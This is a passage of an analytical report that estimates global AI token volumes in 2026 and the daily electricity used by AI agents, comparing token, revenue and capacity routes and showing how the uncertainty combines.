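Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) gives the largest published number, more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month "across our surfaces", up from about 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion the year before that. That is about 105 trillion tokens a day. Outside developers' calls to Google's models accounted for about 19 billion tokens a minute, or 27 trillion a day, so roughly three quarters of the total came from elsewhere, presumably Google's own products.

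Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that those interfaces alone processed nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October, or about 46 trillion a day, up 40 percent in three months. If all of Google's traffic had grown as fast as traffic through these interfaces since May, it would now be about 177 trillion tokens a day. If it had kept the previous year's pace of sevenfold annual growth, it would be about 236 trillion.

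The public numbers for OpenAI and Microsoft are older and much narrower. Aubakirova and colleagues put OpenAI's entire API at about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, which excludes ChatGPT. Microsoft said in early 2025 that its Foundry APIs had processed over 100 trillion tokens in a quarter, including 50 trillion in the last month (quoted in Tunguz, 2025, *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?*). The monthly figure works out to about 1.7 trillion tokens a day, which the post mislabels as 1.7 trillion a month. Microsoft described this as a narrow count. Its office assistant Enterprise Chat handled 104 million model calls in a day, which would add about a trillion tokens a day if each call used 10,000 tokens. Tunguz also gives 2 trillion a day for Together AI, a company that hosts open models.

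China's National Data Administration reported that the country was using more than 30 trillion tokens a day at the end of June 2025. Usage has surely grown a great deal since.

| Source | Period | Trillion tokens a day | Main gap or ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all surfaces | May 2026 | 105 | Internal use and non-text tokens |
| Google, developer interfaces only | October 2026 | 46 | Excludes Google's own products |
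| OpenAI, API only | October 2025 | 8.6 | Excludes ChatGPT |
| Microsoft, Foundry APIs | Early 2025 | 1.7 | Excludes Microsoft's other products |
| Together AI | September 2025 | 2 | Open models only |
| China, national total | June 2025 | Over 30 | More than a year old |
| OpenRouter | October 2026 | 25 | Overlaps with the providers' own totals |

The most troublesome ambiguity is whether a total includes cached input. OpenRouter's clearly does, since cached prompts make up most of its agents' tokens. The published totals in the other rows are not broken down by token type. If a provider left out cache reads, and 80 percent of its traffic came from the cache, its total would be five times as large under OpenRouter's definition.

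Google's word "surfaces" could also include the company's own engineers and their agents, or text that Google generates for search results without anyone asking a chatbot for it. Gemini also processes images, sound and video as tokens. All of these belong in a total for generative AI, but some would have to be excluded from a total for customers' text requests.

### Does OpenRouter carry 1 percent of world inference?

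SaaStr reports an estimate by OpenRouter's Chris Clark that OpenRouter handles 1 percent of the world's tokens, but gives no derivation. The estimate is based on OpenRouter traffic of about 28 trillion tokens a week around May or June 2026. If the estimate is right, the world processed about 2,800 trillion tokens a week, or 400 trillion a day.

Google's 105 trillion tokens a day, OpenAI's 8.6 trillion, Microsoft's 1.7 trillion and Together AI's 2 trillion add up to 117 trillion. Adding China's 30 trillion brings the sum to about 147 trillion, a little over a third of the total that Clark's claim requires. The sum is an underestimate because four of the five figures were between eight months and more than a year old by then, and because it leaves out ChatGPT, Claude and Meta.

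One way to estimate other developers' token totals is to assume that they process as many tokens per chip as Google does. Google's announced totals for July 2025 and May 2026 imply that it processed about 60 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025. If DeepMind's models ran on 0.6 million H100-equivalents, each H100-equivalent handled about 100 million tokens a day. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents for inference, which at the same rate would process 140 trillion tokens a day. The three companies' total would then be 200 trillion a day at the end of 2025, and 350 trillion by May 2026 if OpenAI and Anthropic grew as fast as Google.

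So 400 trillion a day is plausible for the middle of 2026, though the assumption behind this check is shaky. Google may get more tokens from each chip by using small models in its products. Coding agents shift the estimate in the opposite direction, because they reread so much cached text, which takes little computing. A total of 200 or 800 trillion would fit the evidence about as well, which would make OpenRouter's share 2 percent or half a percent, respectively.

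The total of 400 trillion tokens a day can also be checked against energy use. If half of the five developers' chips ran models for users, that half drew about 2.8 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At OpenAI's growth rate of threefold a year, that would be 4.4 gigawatts by the end of May, or 105 gigawatt-hours a day. Dividing by 400 trillion tokens gives about 260 watt-hours per million. Couch's coefficients give about 60 for agent traffic that comes almost entirely from the cache and almost 400 with no caching, so an average of 260 is plausible for a mixture of agents, chat and search. If much of the 400 trillion ran on chips outside the five companies, the same electricity would have produced fewer tokens, and the average would be too high to be plausible.

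Clark's 1 percent estimate of OpenRouter's share of the world's tokens shouldn't be applied to newer traffic. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* reports 172 trillion tokens for 5 to 11 October, or about 25 trillion a day. It describes this as the amount AI models processed worldwide, but the data cover only OpenRouter. If OpenRouter's share were still 1 percent, the world would be processing almost 2,500 trillion tokens a day, six times the 400 trillion implied by Clark's estimate a few months earlier. Google's developer traffic grew only about 1.7-fold between May and October. If world traffic grew by the same factor, it is now about 670 trillion tokens a day, and OpenRouter's share has risen to almost 4 percent.

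Its share may have risen again since. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*, DeepSeek alone later reached 100 trillion tokens on the gateway in one week, more than three times the traffic Clark had expected for all models combined. The model costs less than a cent per million input tokens there after caching, so growth in such cheap traffic is weak evidence of how busy the world's most expensive chips are.

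The gateway's share of spending is harder to inflate in this way. At Walker's average price for late September, $0.14 per million tokens, the gateway's 164 trillion tokens a week cost customers about $23 million, or $1.2 billion a year. That is under 3 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue alone in May.

### From revenue to megawatts

Josh You's check on Couch's January estimate multiplied 75.5 watt-hours per dollar by Anthropic's revenue, then about $10 billion a year, and the result looked plausible given the company's capacity. The same formula works for any later revenue figure:

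power = annual revenue × energy per dollar ÷ 8,760 hours.

Anthropic's annual run rate, meaning current revenue scaled up to a full year, has since risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI. At Couch's factor of 86 megawatts per $10 billion, $45 billion corresponds to about 390 megawatts.

The calculation is partly circular because Couch scaled his energy values from Anthropic's prices, which makes energy per dollar about the same for any mix of tokens. Agreement with Anthropic's capacity therefore can't show that a cache read uses a tenth of the energy of fresh input. If Anthropic doubled its prices and lost no customers, the estimate would double even though the chips did the same work. The comparison still tests the energy per dollar, because the capacity figure isn't derived from Anthropic's prices.

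That test now looks less favourable to Couch's factor than it did in January. Anthropic had about 1,380 megawatts of computing equipment at the end of 2025. If inference took 40 to 50 percent of it, the average draw, including buildings, was about 440 to 550 megawatts. For May, the draw can also be estimated from compute spending. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter, or $24 billion a year. Half of that would rent roughly 690,000 to 910,000 H100-equivalents at $1.50 to $2 an hour, each drawing about 930 watts.

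| Date | Annual run rate | Couch's factor | Estimate from capacity or compute spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 78 MW | 440–550 MW |
| May 2026 | $45 billion | 390 MW | 640–850 MW |

Couch's factor comes out about six times too low in December and about two times too low in May. Both gaps are within or close to the uncertainty in his coefficients. Some of the difference is computing that no customer pays list price for, such as free use, discounted subscriptions and chips idle between busy hours. Anthropic may also pay well above $2 an hour for SpaceX's chips, which would lower the May estimate.

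Anthropic's revenue grew fivefold in about five months, while its computing grew much less. On these estimates, the electricity used per dollar of revenue fell from around 490 watt-hours to about 145. A factor for converting dollars into energy measured in one quarter can therefore be several times too high two quarters later.

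## A daily estimate, its uncertainty and the share of inference

Multiplying the world's daily tokens by the agents' share of them and by the energy per token gives a first estimate:

400 trillion tokens × 84% × 53 Wh per million tokens ≈ 18 GWh a day,

or a steady 0.74 gigawatts. The three inputs don't describe the same thing. The 400 trillion follows from the claim on SaaStr that OpenRouter carries 1 percent of the world's inference, and it dates from around May or June 2026. The 84 percent is the agents' share on OpenRouter on 10 August, leaving out mixed keys. The 53 watt-hours come from Hausfather's eight weeks with Claude Code, as he described them on Skeptical Science. The calculation therefore applies one heavy user's energy per token, and one gateway's agent share, to all the AI models in the world.

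### Better inputs

Other estimates also put the world total near 400 trillion tokens a day in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites the research newsletter Exponential View's figure of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 430 trillion a day. *AI Token Demand Shattering Forecasts*, from the investment research firm I/O Fund, puts the total near 370 trillion, with a floor of 300 trillion. These estimates may well draw on the same company announcements, so their agreement isn't strong evidence.

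TechRadar's *Today, the token economy is emerging* reports official data showing that China used 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up from 100 trillion at the end of 2025. Replacing the June 2025 figure of 30 trillion with the March figure brings the announced totals for Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Together AI and China to about 257 trillion, almost two thirds of 400 trillion. However, CGTN (2026) gives more than 120 trillion a day for ByteDance's assistant Doubao alone, which fits poorly with the national total because it would leave less than 20 trillion for all other Chinese models. ByteDance and the official statisticians may count tokens differently.

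For October 2026 the central value is 670 trillion, which assumes that world traffic has grown as fast as Google's developer traffic since May. The low value of 300 trillion is I/O Fund's floor with no later growth added. The high value of 1,500 trillion is slightly above the level that traffic would reach if it grew tenfold a year from 430 trillion in April.

The gateway's 84 percent is too high for the world as a whole, because most consumer chat never passes through a gateway. Google's own products handled about 78 trillion tokens a day in May. Together with Doubao's 120 trillion, that is about half of the 400 trillion total. If agents accounted for 15 percent of the Google and Doubao tokens (an invented figure) and 80 percent of the rest, their share of the total would be about 48 percent. The estimate below uses 50 percent as its central value.

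The true share could be much higher. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that Codex generated 63 percent of output tokens at organisations outside OpenAI and 16.5 percent among individual users. Agents' share of output understates their share of all tokens, because output is only about 1 percent of agents' tokens on OpenRouter but 12 percent of people's. At those ratios, 16.5 percent of output corresponds to 70 percent of all tokens. ChatGPT conversations may have a different mix from OpenRouter's, but the calculation supports setting the high value at 80 percent.

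The energy value of 60 watt-hours per million tokens assumes frontier models and 96 percent cache reads. Agents on the gateway reuse less text, which would raise the figure to about 100 if they all used frontier models. But many use smaller models, and if half of the tokens went to models that need a sixth of the energy, the average would be 58, so 60 remains a fair central value.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Source and date | Section |
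|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World tokens a day | 300 trillion | 670 trillion | 1,500 trillion | SaaStr, Epoch AI and I/O Fund, 2026, scaled to October | Total AI computing |
| Agents' share of tokens | 25% | 50% | 80% | OpenRouter, September 2026; Axios, June 2026 | Gateway traffic |
| Wh per million agent tokens | 10 | 60 | 300 | Cho and colleagues, Couch, Yan and colleagues, 2026 | Energy per token |
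| Middle count's part of agents' energy | 75% | 82% | 95% | Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | Session logs |
| Narrow count's part of agents' energy | 5% | 20% | 50% | Judgement; Anthropic, June 2025 | Counts of tool calls |
| Tools' energy relative to model calls | 1% | 10% | 90% | Fortuna and colleagues, 2026, and others | Counts of tool calls |
| Research power at five developers | 5 GW | 7 GW | 10 GW | Epoch AI, end of 2025, scaled to October | Total AI computing |
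| Part of research power in runs that agents start | 1% | 15% | 50% | Anthropic, July 2026 | Agents inside AI companies |

With the central values, the calculation becomes

670 trillion × 50% × 60 Wh per million tokens ≈ 20 GWh a day,

or 0.84 gigawatts. It lands close to the first estimate by coincidence, because the higher token total and the lower agent share almost exactly cancel.

### The three counts, training and tools

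The 20 gigawatt-hours are the broad count.

| Item | GWh a day | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| Broad count | 20 | 840 MW |
| Middle count | 16 | 690 MW |
| Narrow count, without training | 4 | 170 MW |
| Tool execution | 2 | 80 MW |
| Training that agents start | 25 | 1,050 MW |

The middle count is fairly reliable compared with the broad one, but slightly too low. It should include the second call an ordinary chatbot makes when it searches the web and then answers, but the 50 percent share for agents leaves out most of these calls.

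The narrow count is mostly a judgement, because no company publishes how much of its traffic comes from sub-agents or from jobs that agents have scheduled. Sub-agents may use 73 percent of the tokens in a research system like Anthropic's, but many coding sessions launch none.

The training figure starts from the average power of the five largest developers' chips, about 5.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If half of that goes to research and grows at OpenAI's threefold annual rate, research uses 7 gigawatts in October 2026, and 15 percent of that is about 1 gigawatt. If this is right, including training raises the narrow count from 4 to 29 gigawatt-hours a day, which is more than all the model calls in agent sessions use. But the 15 percent is only a working value, so training has its own row. Tool-using attempts in reinforcement learning would need another row, but no public data exists to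 estimate their size.

### Agents' share of inference

Agents account for about 50 percent of language-model inference by tokens in this estimate. Their share by cost is lower because most of their tokens are cache reads. On the gateway, people's tokens cost 4.6 times as much per million as agentic tokens at the same prices, so the agents' half of the tokens would make up 18 percent of the cost.

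But agents tend to use more expensive models. If Opus is priced at $5 per million input tokens and everything else at Sonnet's $2, Anthropic's figures on Opus use imply that the average price in Claude Code is about 1.6 times that in the company's chat and office applications. Google's search summaries and free chatbots presumably run on even cheaper models, so a ratio of 2 seems reasonable worldwide. That ratio raises the agents' share of cost to 30 percent.

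The share by energy depends on how much more electricity an output token takes than an input token. Couch's coefficients follow prices, so they give 30 percent again. The coefficients measured by Cho and colleagues weight output more heavily, so they give 16 percent. That weighting is probably too heavy, so the central value is 25 percent.

| Agents' share of language-model inference | Low | Central | High |
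|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Cost at list prices | 7% | 30% | 72% |
| Energy | 3% | 25% | 72% |

The low and high values for cost and energy combine several unfavourable assumptions, so they are unlikely. The cost values use the same token shares as the first row and assume that agents' models cost one to three times as much as the models people use.

All three shares leave out recommendation systems and other AI that doesn't process language. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), an investor's report, says inference takes about two thirds of all AI computing. Two thirds of the estimated 28 gigawatts for all AI work in October is about 450 gigawatt-hours a day. Twenty gigawatt-hours is between 4 and 5 percent of that total.

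### The revenue and capacity routes

We can also estimate agents' energy use from spending on AI. DeLong reports in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows* that customers paid about $30 billion for generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, or $333 million a day. If 30 percent of that paid for agents' work, spending on agents was $100 million a day. At Couch's 75.5 watt-hours per dollar, they would use about 8 gigawatt-hours a day. Anthropic's data-centre capacity implies much more energy per dollar, about 490 watt-hours at the end of 2025 and 145 in May 2026. At those rates, the same spending would correspond to 49 and 15 gigawatt-hours a day, respectively.

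The token route gives about 13 gigawatt-hours for the same quarter, if Exponential View's figure of 40 quadrillion tokens covers that quarter. This is within the revenue route's range of 8 to 49 gigawatt-hours. Both results may be too high for the start of the year, because agents had only just caught up with people on OpenRouter.

The capacity route starts from chips. The five developers' inference drew about 2.8 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If it grew at OpenAI's rate, it would draw 7 gigawatts in October, or 168 gigawatt-hours a day. A quarter of that is 42 gigawatt-hours, twice the token route's result. Idle chips explain part of the gap between the two results, and including language models that run on other companies' chips would widen it.

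The three routes are less independent than they look.

| Input | Token route | Revenue route | Capacity route |
|---|---|---|---|
| World token total | Yes | No | No |
| Agents' share of tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenRouter's mix of token types | Only as a check | Yes | Yes |
| Couch's energy values | Yes | For the lowest result | Only their proportions |
| Data-centre power | Only as a check | For the higher results | Yes |

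If agents' true share of tokens were 25 percent instead of 50, all three results would be too high, and comparing them would not reveal the error. The comparison is a better test of energy per token, and it suggests that 60 watt-hours is more likely too low than too high. Together, the results suggest between 20 and 40 gigawatt-hours a day for the broad count.

### How uncertainty combines

Suppose an estimate is the product of three factors. One is uncertain by a factor of 3, meaning the true value probably lies between a third and three times the central value, and the other two are each uncertain by a factor of 2. Multiplying these uncertainties gives a factor of 12, which overstates the uncertainty of the product because all three errors would have to reach their limits in the same direction. If each factor has a 5 percent chance of exceeding its upper limit, the chance that three independent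 factors all do so is 1 in 8,000.

The usual method treats each factor as log-normal, like the researchers' spending at OpenAI. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and for independent factors the variances of those logarithms add. If *f*<sub>1</sub>, *f*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the uncertainty factors at one confidence level, the product's uncertainty at the same level is

*F* = exp √[(ln *f*<sub>1</sub>)² + (ln *f*<sub>2</sub>)² + …].

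For 3, 2 and 2 this gives exp(1.47), or about 4.4.

Correlation adds a term 2*ρ* ln *f*<sub>i</sub> ln *f*<sub>j</sub> under the square root for each pair of factors, where *ρ* is the correlation between their logarithms. If every pair in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the product would be uncertain by a factor of 7.7, and with perfect correlation by a factor of 12. Negative correlation reduces the uncertainty. If the two quantities uncertain by a factor of 2 were always wrong by the same proportion in opposite directions, their errors would cancel and leave only the factor of 3.

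For the token route, the ranges in the input table correspond to uncertainty factors of about 2.2 for the token total, 1.8 for the agents' share and 5.5 for energy per token. Combined this way, they give an overall factor of 7.2, which puts the estimate between roughly 3 and 140 gigawatt-hours a day. Setting all the inputs to their low values would instead give 0.75 gigawatt-hours a day, and setting them all to their high values would give 360.

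| Input | Result at low value (GWh) | Result at high value (GWh) | Part of the log variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per token | 3 | 100 | 75% |
| World token total | 9 | 45 | 17% |
| Agents' share of tokens | 10 | 32 | 9% |

Energy per token adds more uncertainty to the estimate than the token total and the agents' share combined. Knowing those two inputs exactly would only reduce the overall uncertainty from a factor of 7.2 to 5.5. For the narrow count, the unknown portion of work that agents delegate adds more uncertainty than the world token total. For training, the share of runs that agents start adds the most. The absolute energy per token doesn't affect the agents' share of inference energy, because doubling every coefficient doubles both the agents' energy and everyone else's.

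These inputs are probably not independent. A world total that includes a lot of cached text or small-model traffic has more tokens and less energy per token. If the correlation between token count and energy per token is −0.5, the uncertainty falls from a factor of 7.2 to 4.9. A correlation of +0.5 would raise it to 9.9, but it is harder to think of a reason why the two would rise together.

The capacity evidence narrows the range further. At 140 gigawatt-hours a day, agents would use more than four fifths of the five developers' estimated inference power. At 3 gigawatt-hours, they would use only a tiny part of it, even though they account for much of the traffic. A range of 5 to 100 gigawatt-hours a day is therefore a reasonable judgement.

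The central value of a log-normal estimate is its median, and the mean is higher because the upper tail is longer. If the factor of 7.2 is a 90 percent range, the mean is about 41 gigawatt-hours, twice the median. The mean is the appropriate figure for planning electricity supply for an average outcome.

### A model that simulates agents' calls separately

*Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, November 2026) describes a simulation, SULLEE, that handles uncertainty in a similar way, but for one institution at a time. It estimates the energy of a single request and then adds up a year's requests at an Australian university.

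The energy of a request depends on its input and output tokens:

*E* = *P* × (*T*<sub>in</sub> *t*<sub>pre</sub> + *T*<sub>out</sub> *t*<sub>dec</sub>) ÷ 3,600.

Here *P* is the power of the computing equipment in watts, each *T* is a number of tokens, and *t*<sub>pre</sub> and *t*<sub>dec</sub> are the seconds needed to process an input token and generate an output token. The simulation then multiplies the result by building overhead and by 1.31 to cover networking, spare capacity and uneven demand. Garland and Heneghan tuned one efficiency setting on six of Nvidia's published speed tests. The model predicted the results of 12 of 13 other tests to within a factor of two.

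To get a year's total, the simulation multiplies the number of students and staff by the fraction who use AI each week, their messages per week and the weeks they are active. Agents' calls come on top of these messages:

agents' calls = human messages × workflows started per message × calls per workflow.

Some of those calls also include 3,000 to 50,000 extra tokens of context to represent retrieved documents and tool results. The table shows the results for a university with 20,000 students.

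| | 2026, observed use | 2026, with institutional support | 2030, high integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human messages a year (millions) | 17.2 | 32.1 | 64.6 |
| Model calls a year (millions) | 19.4 | 44.2 | 140.2 |
| Calls per message | 1.13 | 1.38 | 2.17 |
| Mean electricity (MWh a year) | 17.3 | 53.9 | 287.4 |
| 5th to 95th percentile (MWh a year) | 3.1–47.1 | 9.8–144.8 | 41.5–830.7 |

Agent workflows use about 8 percent of the electricity in the observed-use scenario and 78 percent in the 2030 scenario. Calls per message about double, so most of the increase comes from each call using more energy. The added context accounts for 43 percent of the electricity in the 2030 scenario.

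In the simulation, the median request uses 0.297 watt-hours and the mean is 0.797. Multiplying the number of human messages by the median would understate electricity use by a factor of 3.4 this year and 15 in 2030. Multiplying the number of all model calls by the mean would still capture only 39 percent of the 2030 total, because agents' calls use more electricity than the average request.

The numbers for agents are assumptions. Garland and Heneghan based the number of workflows and the calls per workflow on evidence that agents make many calls, but didn't fit them to data from any university. They describe the range for added context as a broad modelling range, not a measured distribution. They also assume the mix of tasks and an equal weight for each of four model designs that stand in for closed frontier models.

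Some of these choices probably push the results in opposite directions. The energy equation applies a single rate to all input, with no discount for cached text, so it may overstate the energy of agents' calls. But the ratio of 1.13 calls per message is far below the 7 to 12 found among users of coding agents, which may make the estimate too low. The university's 17.3 megawatt-hours a year is 47 kilowatt-hours a day. Sixteen people who worked with agents as heavily as Hausfather did would use about that much, so a single busy research group could double the total.

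The sampling method is sound and also applies to the world estimate. The simulation lets differences between individual requests average out, since they nearly vanish in a total of millions. It draws the model design and similar unknowns once per simulated university and keeps them for the whole year, because a wrong assumption about the model affects every request in the same way. These shared unknowns keep the ranges wide, at about a factor of four either side of the middle, and simulating more requests would not narrow them.

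The simulation excludes training and the energy that tools use. It covers only one kind of institution, so its estimate of agents' share can't be applied worldwide. Universities with their own logs could replace the assumed values with measured ones.

### Recent growth and the limits on it

Token counts are growing at very different rates. Google's total rose almost sevenfold in the year to May 2026. China's rose 1.4-fold in the first three months of 2026, a rate of nearly fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that world demand is growing around tenfold a year. On OpenRouter, traffic from agentic keys rose 14-fold in the six months to August, far faster than any of these.

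Renascence's *AI Agents Overtake Humans as Top Token Users on OpenRouter* (2026) dates the start of OpenRouter's 14-fold rise to February 2025, a year too early. With that date, the rise would have taken 18 months, or about sixfold a year. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* adds that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60 percent as customers moved to cheaper models. That move, like the rise in caching, kept computing from growing as fast as tokens.

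The supply of chips grows more slowly than demand. In Epoch AI's model, the number of tokens the world's chips can produce with a fixed model rises 3.4-fold a year. That capacity depends heavily on context length. The Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate about 20 billion output tokens a second for requests with 8,000 input tokens, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000. Epoch AI treats each request as a single turn, without reuse from earlier turns, so agents with good caching could get more out of the same chips. The drop in output still matters for agents because their contexts are long.

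Epoch AI estimates that if every developer who uses AI daily used it as intensively as staff at Meta or Apple, they would demand between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper end is well beyond what Blackwell chips could supply at the longest context. If demand reached that level, prices for the largest models would rise and users would move easier work to smaller ones. Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026) forecast that a chip shortage would last 12 to 18 months from May 2026.

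While chips are scarce, electricity is easier to forecast than tokens:

growth in agents' energy = growth in inference power × growth in agents' share of it.

AI power use is growing about 2.25-fold a year. If agents' share of inference energy stays at 25 percent, their energy use would rise from 20 to about 45 gigawatt-hours a day by October 2027, or to about 72 gigawatt-hours a day if their share rises to 40 percent. The number of tokens agents use could rise tenfold without exceeding either figure if caching, smaller models and better chips reduced the energy per token enough.

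### Forecasts to 2027 and 2030

Goldman Sachs expects token use to grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, to 120 quadrillion a month. Its analysts simulated common uses, such as booking travel and answering customer calls, and counted the tokens each would take. The forecast implies a base of 5 quadrillion a month in 2026, or about 164 trillion a day, which is well under half of the other estimates for the first half of the year. Starting from 400 trillion a day, use would need to grow only tenfold in four years, or about 1.8-fold a year, to reach the 2030 figure, so either the forecast is too low or growth is about to slow sharply.

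Agents account for about 101 of the 120 quadrillion monthly tokens, according to I/O Fund, but only 30 percent of queries, according to Wccftech's *Goldman Sachs Bets Big On Agentic AI Boom By 2040*. Together, these figures imply that the average agent query uses about 12 times as many tokens as the average non-agent query. That is near the multiples of 4 and 15 that Anthropic found for its own agents, and far below the 1,200 that Bai and colleagues found for coding tasks.

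The electricity needed to meet the forecast depends almost entirely on efficiency. At today's 60 watt-hours per million tokens, 101 quadrillion tokens a month would take about 200 gigawatt-hours a day. Hausfather reports that the energy efficiency of AI chips doubles about every two years, which would reduce this to 50 gigawatt-hours by 2030. Goldman Sachs says the cost of producing a token falls by 60 to 70 percent a year. If energy per token fell at that rate for four years, agents would need only 2 to 5 gigawatt-hours a day in 2030, less than the central estimate for today. Energy may fall more slowly than cost, though, because cost also includes hardware. Cheaper tokens also usually lead people to use more of them.

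Garland and Heneghan calculate that inference would have to become 5.3 times as efficient by 2030 for their high-integration university to use no more electricity than one with institutional support does in 2026. To keep electricity use at the level observed in 2026, inference would have to become almost 17 times as efficient.

Efficiency gains reduce the computing needed for chat more than for agents, because people can read only so many answers, whereas agents can take on longer tasks as tokens get cheaper. Long (2025), in *A generational infrastructure buildout might hinge on AI agents*, calculated that 5 trillion chatbot queries a year, as many as the searches Google handles, would bring in only about $27 billion at the prices of the time. If computing costs fell 1,000-fold in ten years, serving those queries would cost well below $1 billion. Long concluded that the data centres under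 construction would need agents or other demanding uses to fill them. If he is right, the agents' share of energy should keep rising.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025, has a separate forecast for agents inside AI companies. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects that by the end of 2027 the leading company will use 5 to 10 percent of its computing to run AI researchers, 35 percent for their experiments and 20 percent to generate training data. If the company has the 10 gigawatts Dean forecasts, running the researchers at his more exact figure of 6 percent would take 0.6 gigawatts, or 14 gigawatt-hours a day, and their experiments would take 84 gigawatt-hours a day.

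The forecast's hardware numbers have held up well so far. Dean projected 18 million H100-equivalents in the world by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that 16 million were running and 20 million had been sold. The allocation is much more speculative, as Dean acknowledges, because it depends on AI research accelerating as it does in the scenario. Anthropic's internal agents drew an estimated 14 megawatts in August 2026, about 1 percent of the company's capacity at the end of 2025 and presumably a smaller share of its capacity by then. Reaching 5 to 10 percent would take at least a fivefold increase in their share within 16 months. The proportions seem more plausible than the date, because experiments take about six times as much computing as the agents that run them, which agrees with the estimate that training is the largest part of the narrow count.

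### A question precise enough to resolve

A forecast of agents' daily energy use can't be scored, because nobody measures it. OpenRouter's count of agents' tokens is a narrower quantity, but the company publishes it regularly. A usable question would be:

> On average, how many tokens a day in September 2027 will OpenRouter attribute to API keys it classifies as agentic? The answer is the figure OpenRouter publishes by 30 November 2027, including cached tokens and excluding mixed keys. If it publishes only a total and an agentic share for the month, their product is used. If it publishes weekly figures, the average for weeks that end in September is used. If it publishes several versions, the latest counts. If it publishes none of these, or no longer has a separate agentic class, the question is void.

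The figure for late September 2026 was 18.7 trillion. It would reach 64 trillion if it grew 3.4-fold, the rate for chip supply, or 187 trillion if it grew tenfold, the rate for demand. The geometric mean of the two is about 110 trillion. An 80 percent interval should be wide, perhaps 35 to 330 trillion, because one popular free model can shift the gateway's total by 15 percent within days.
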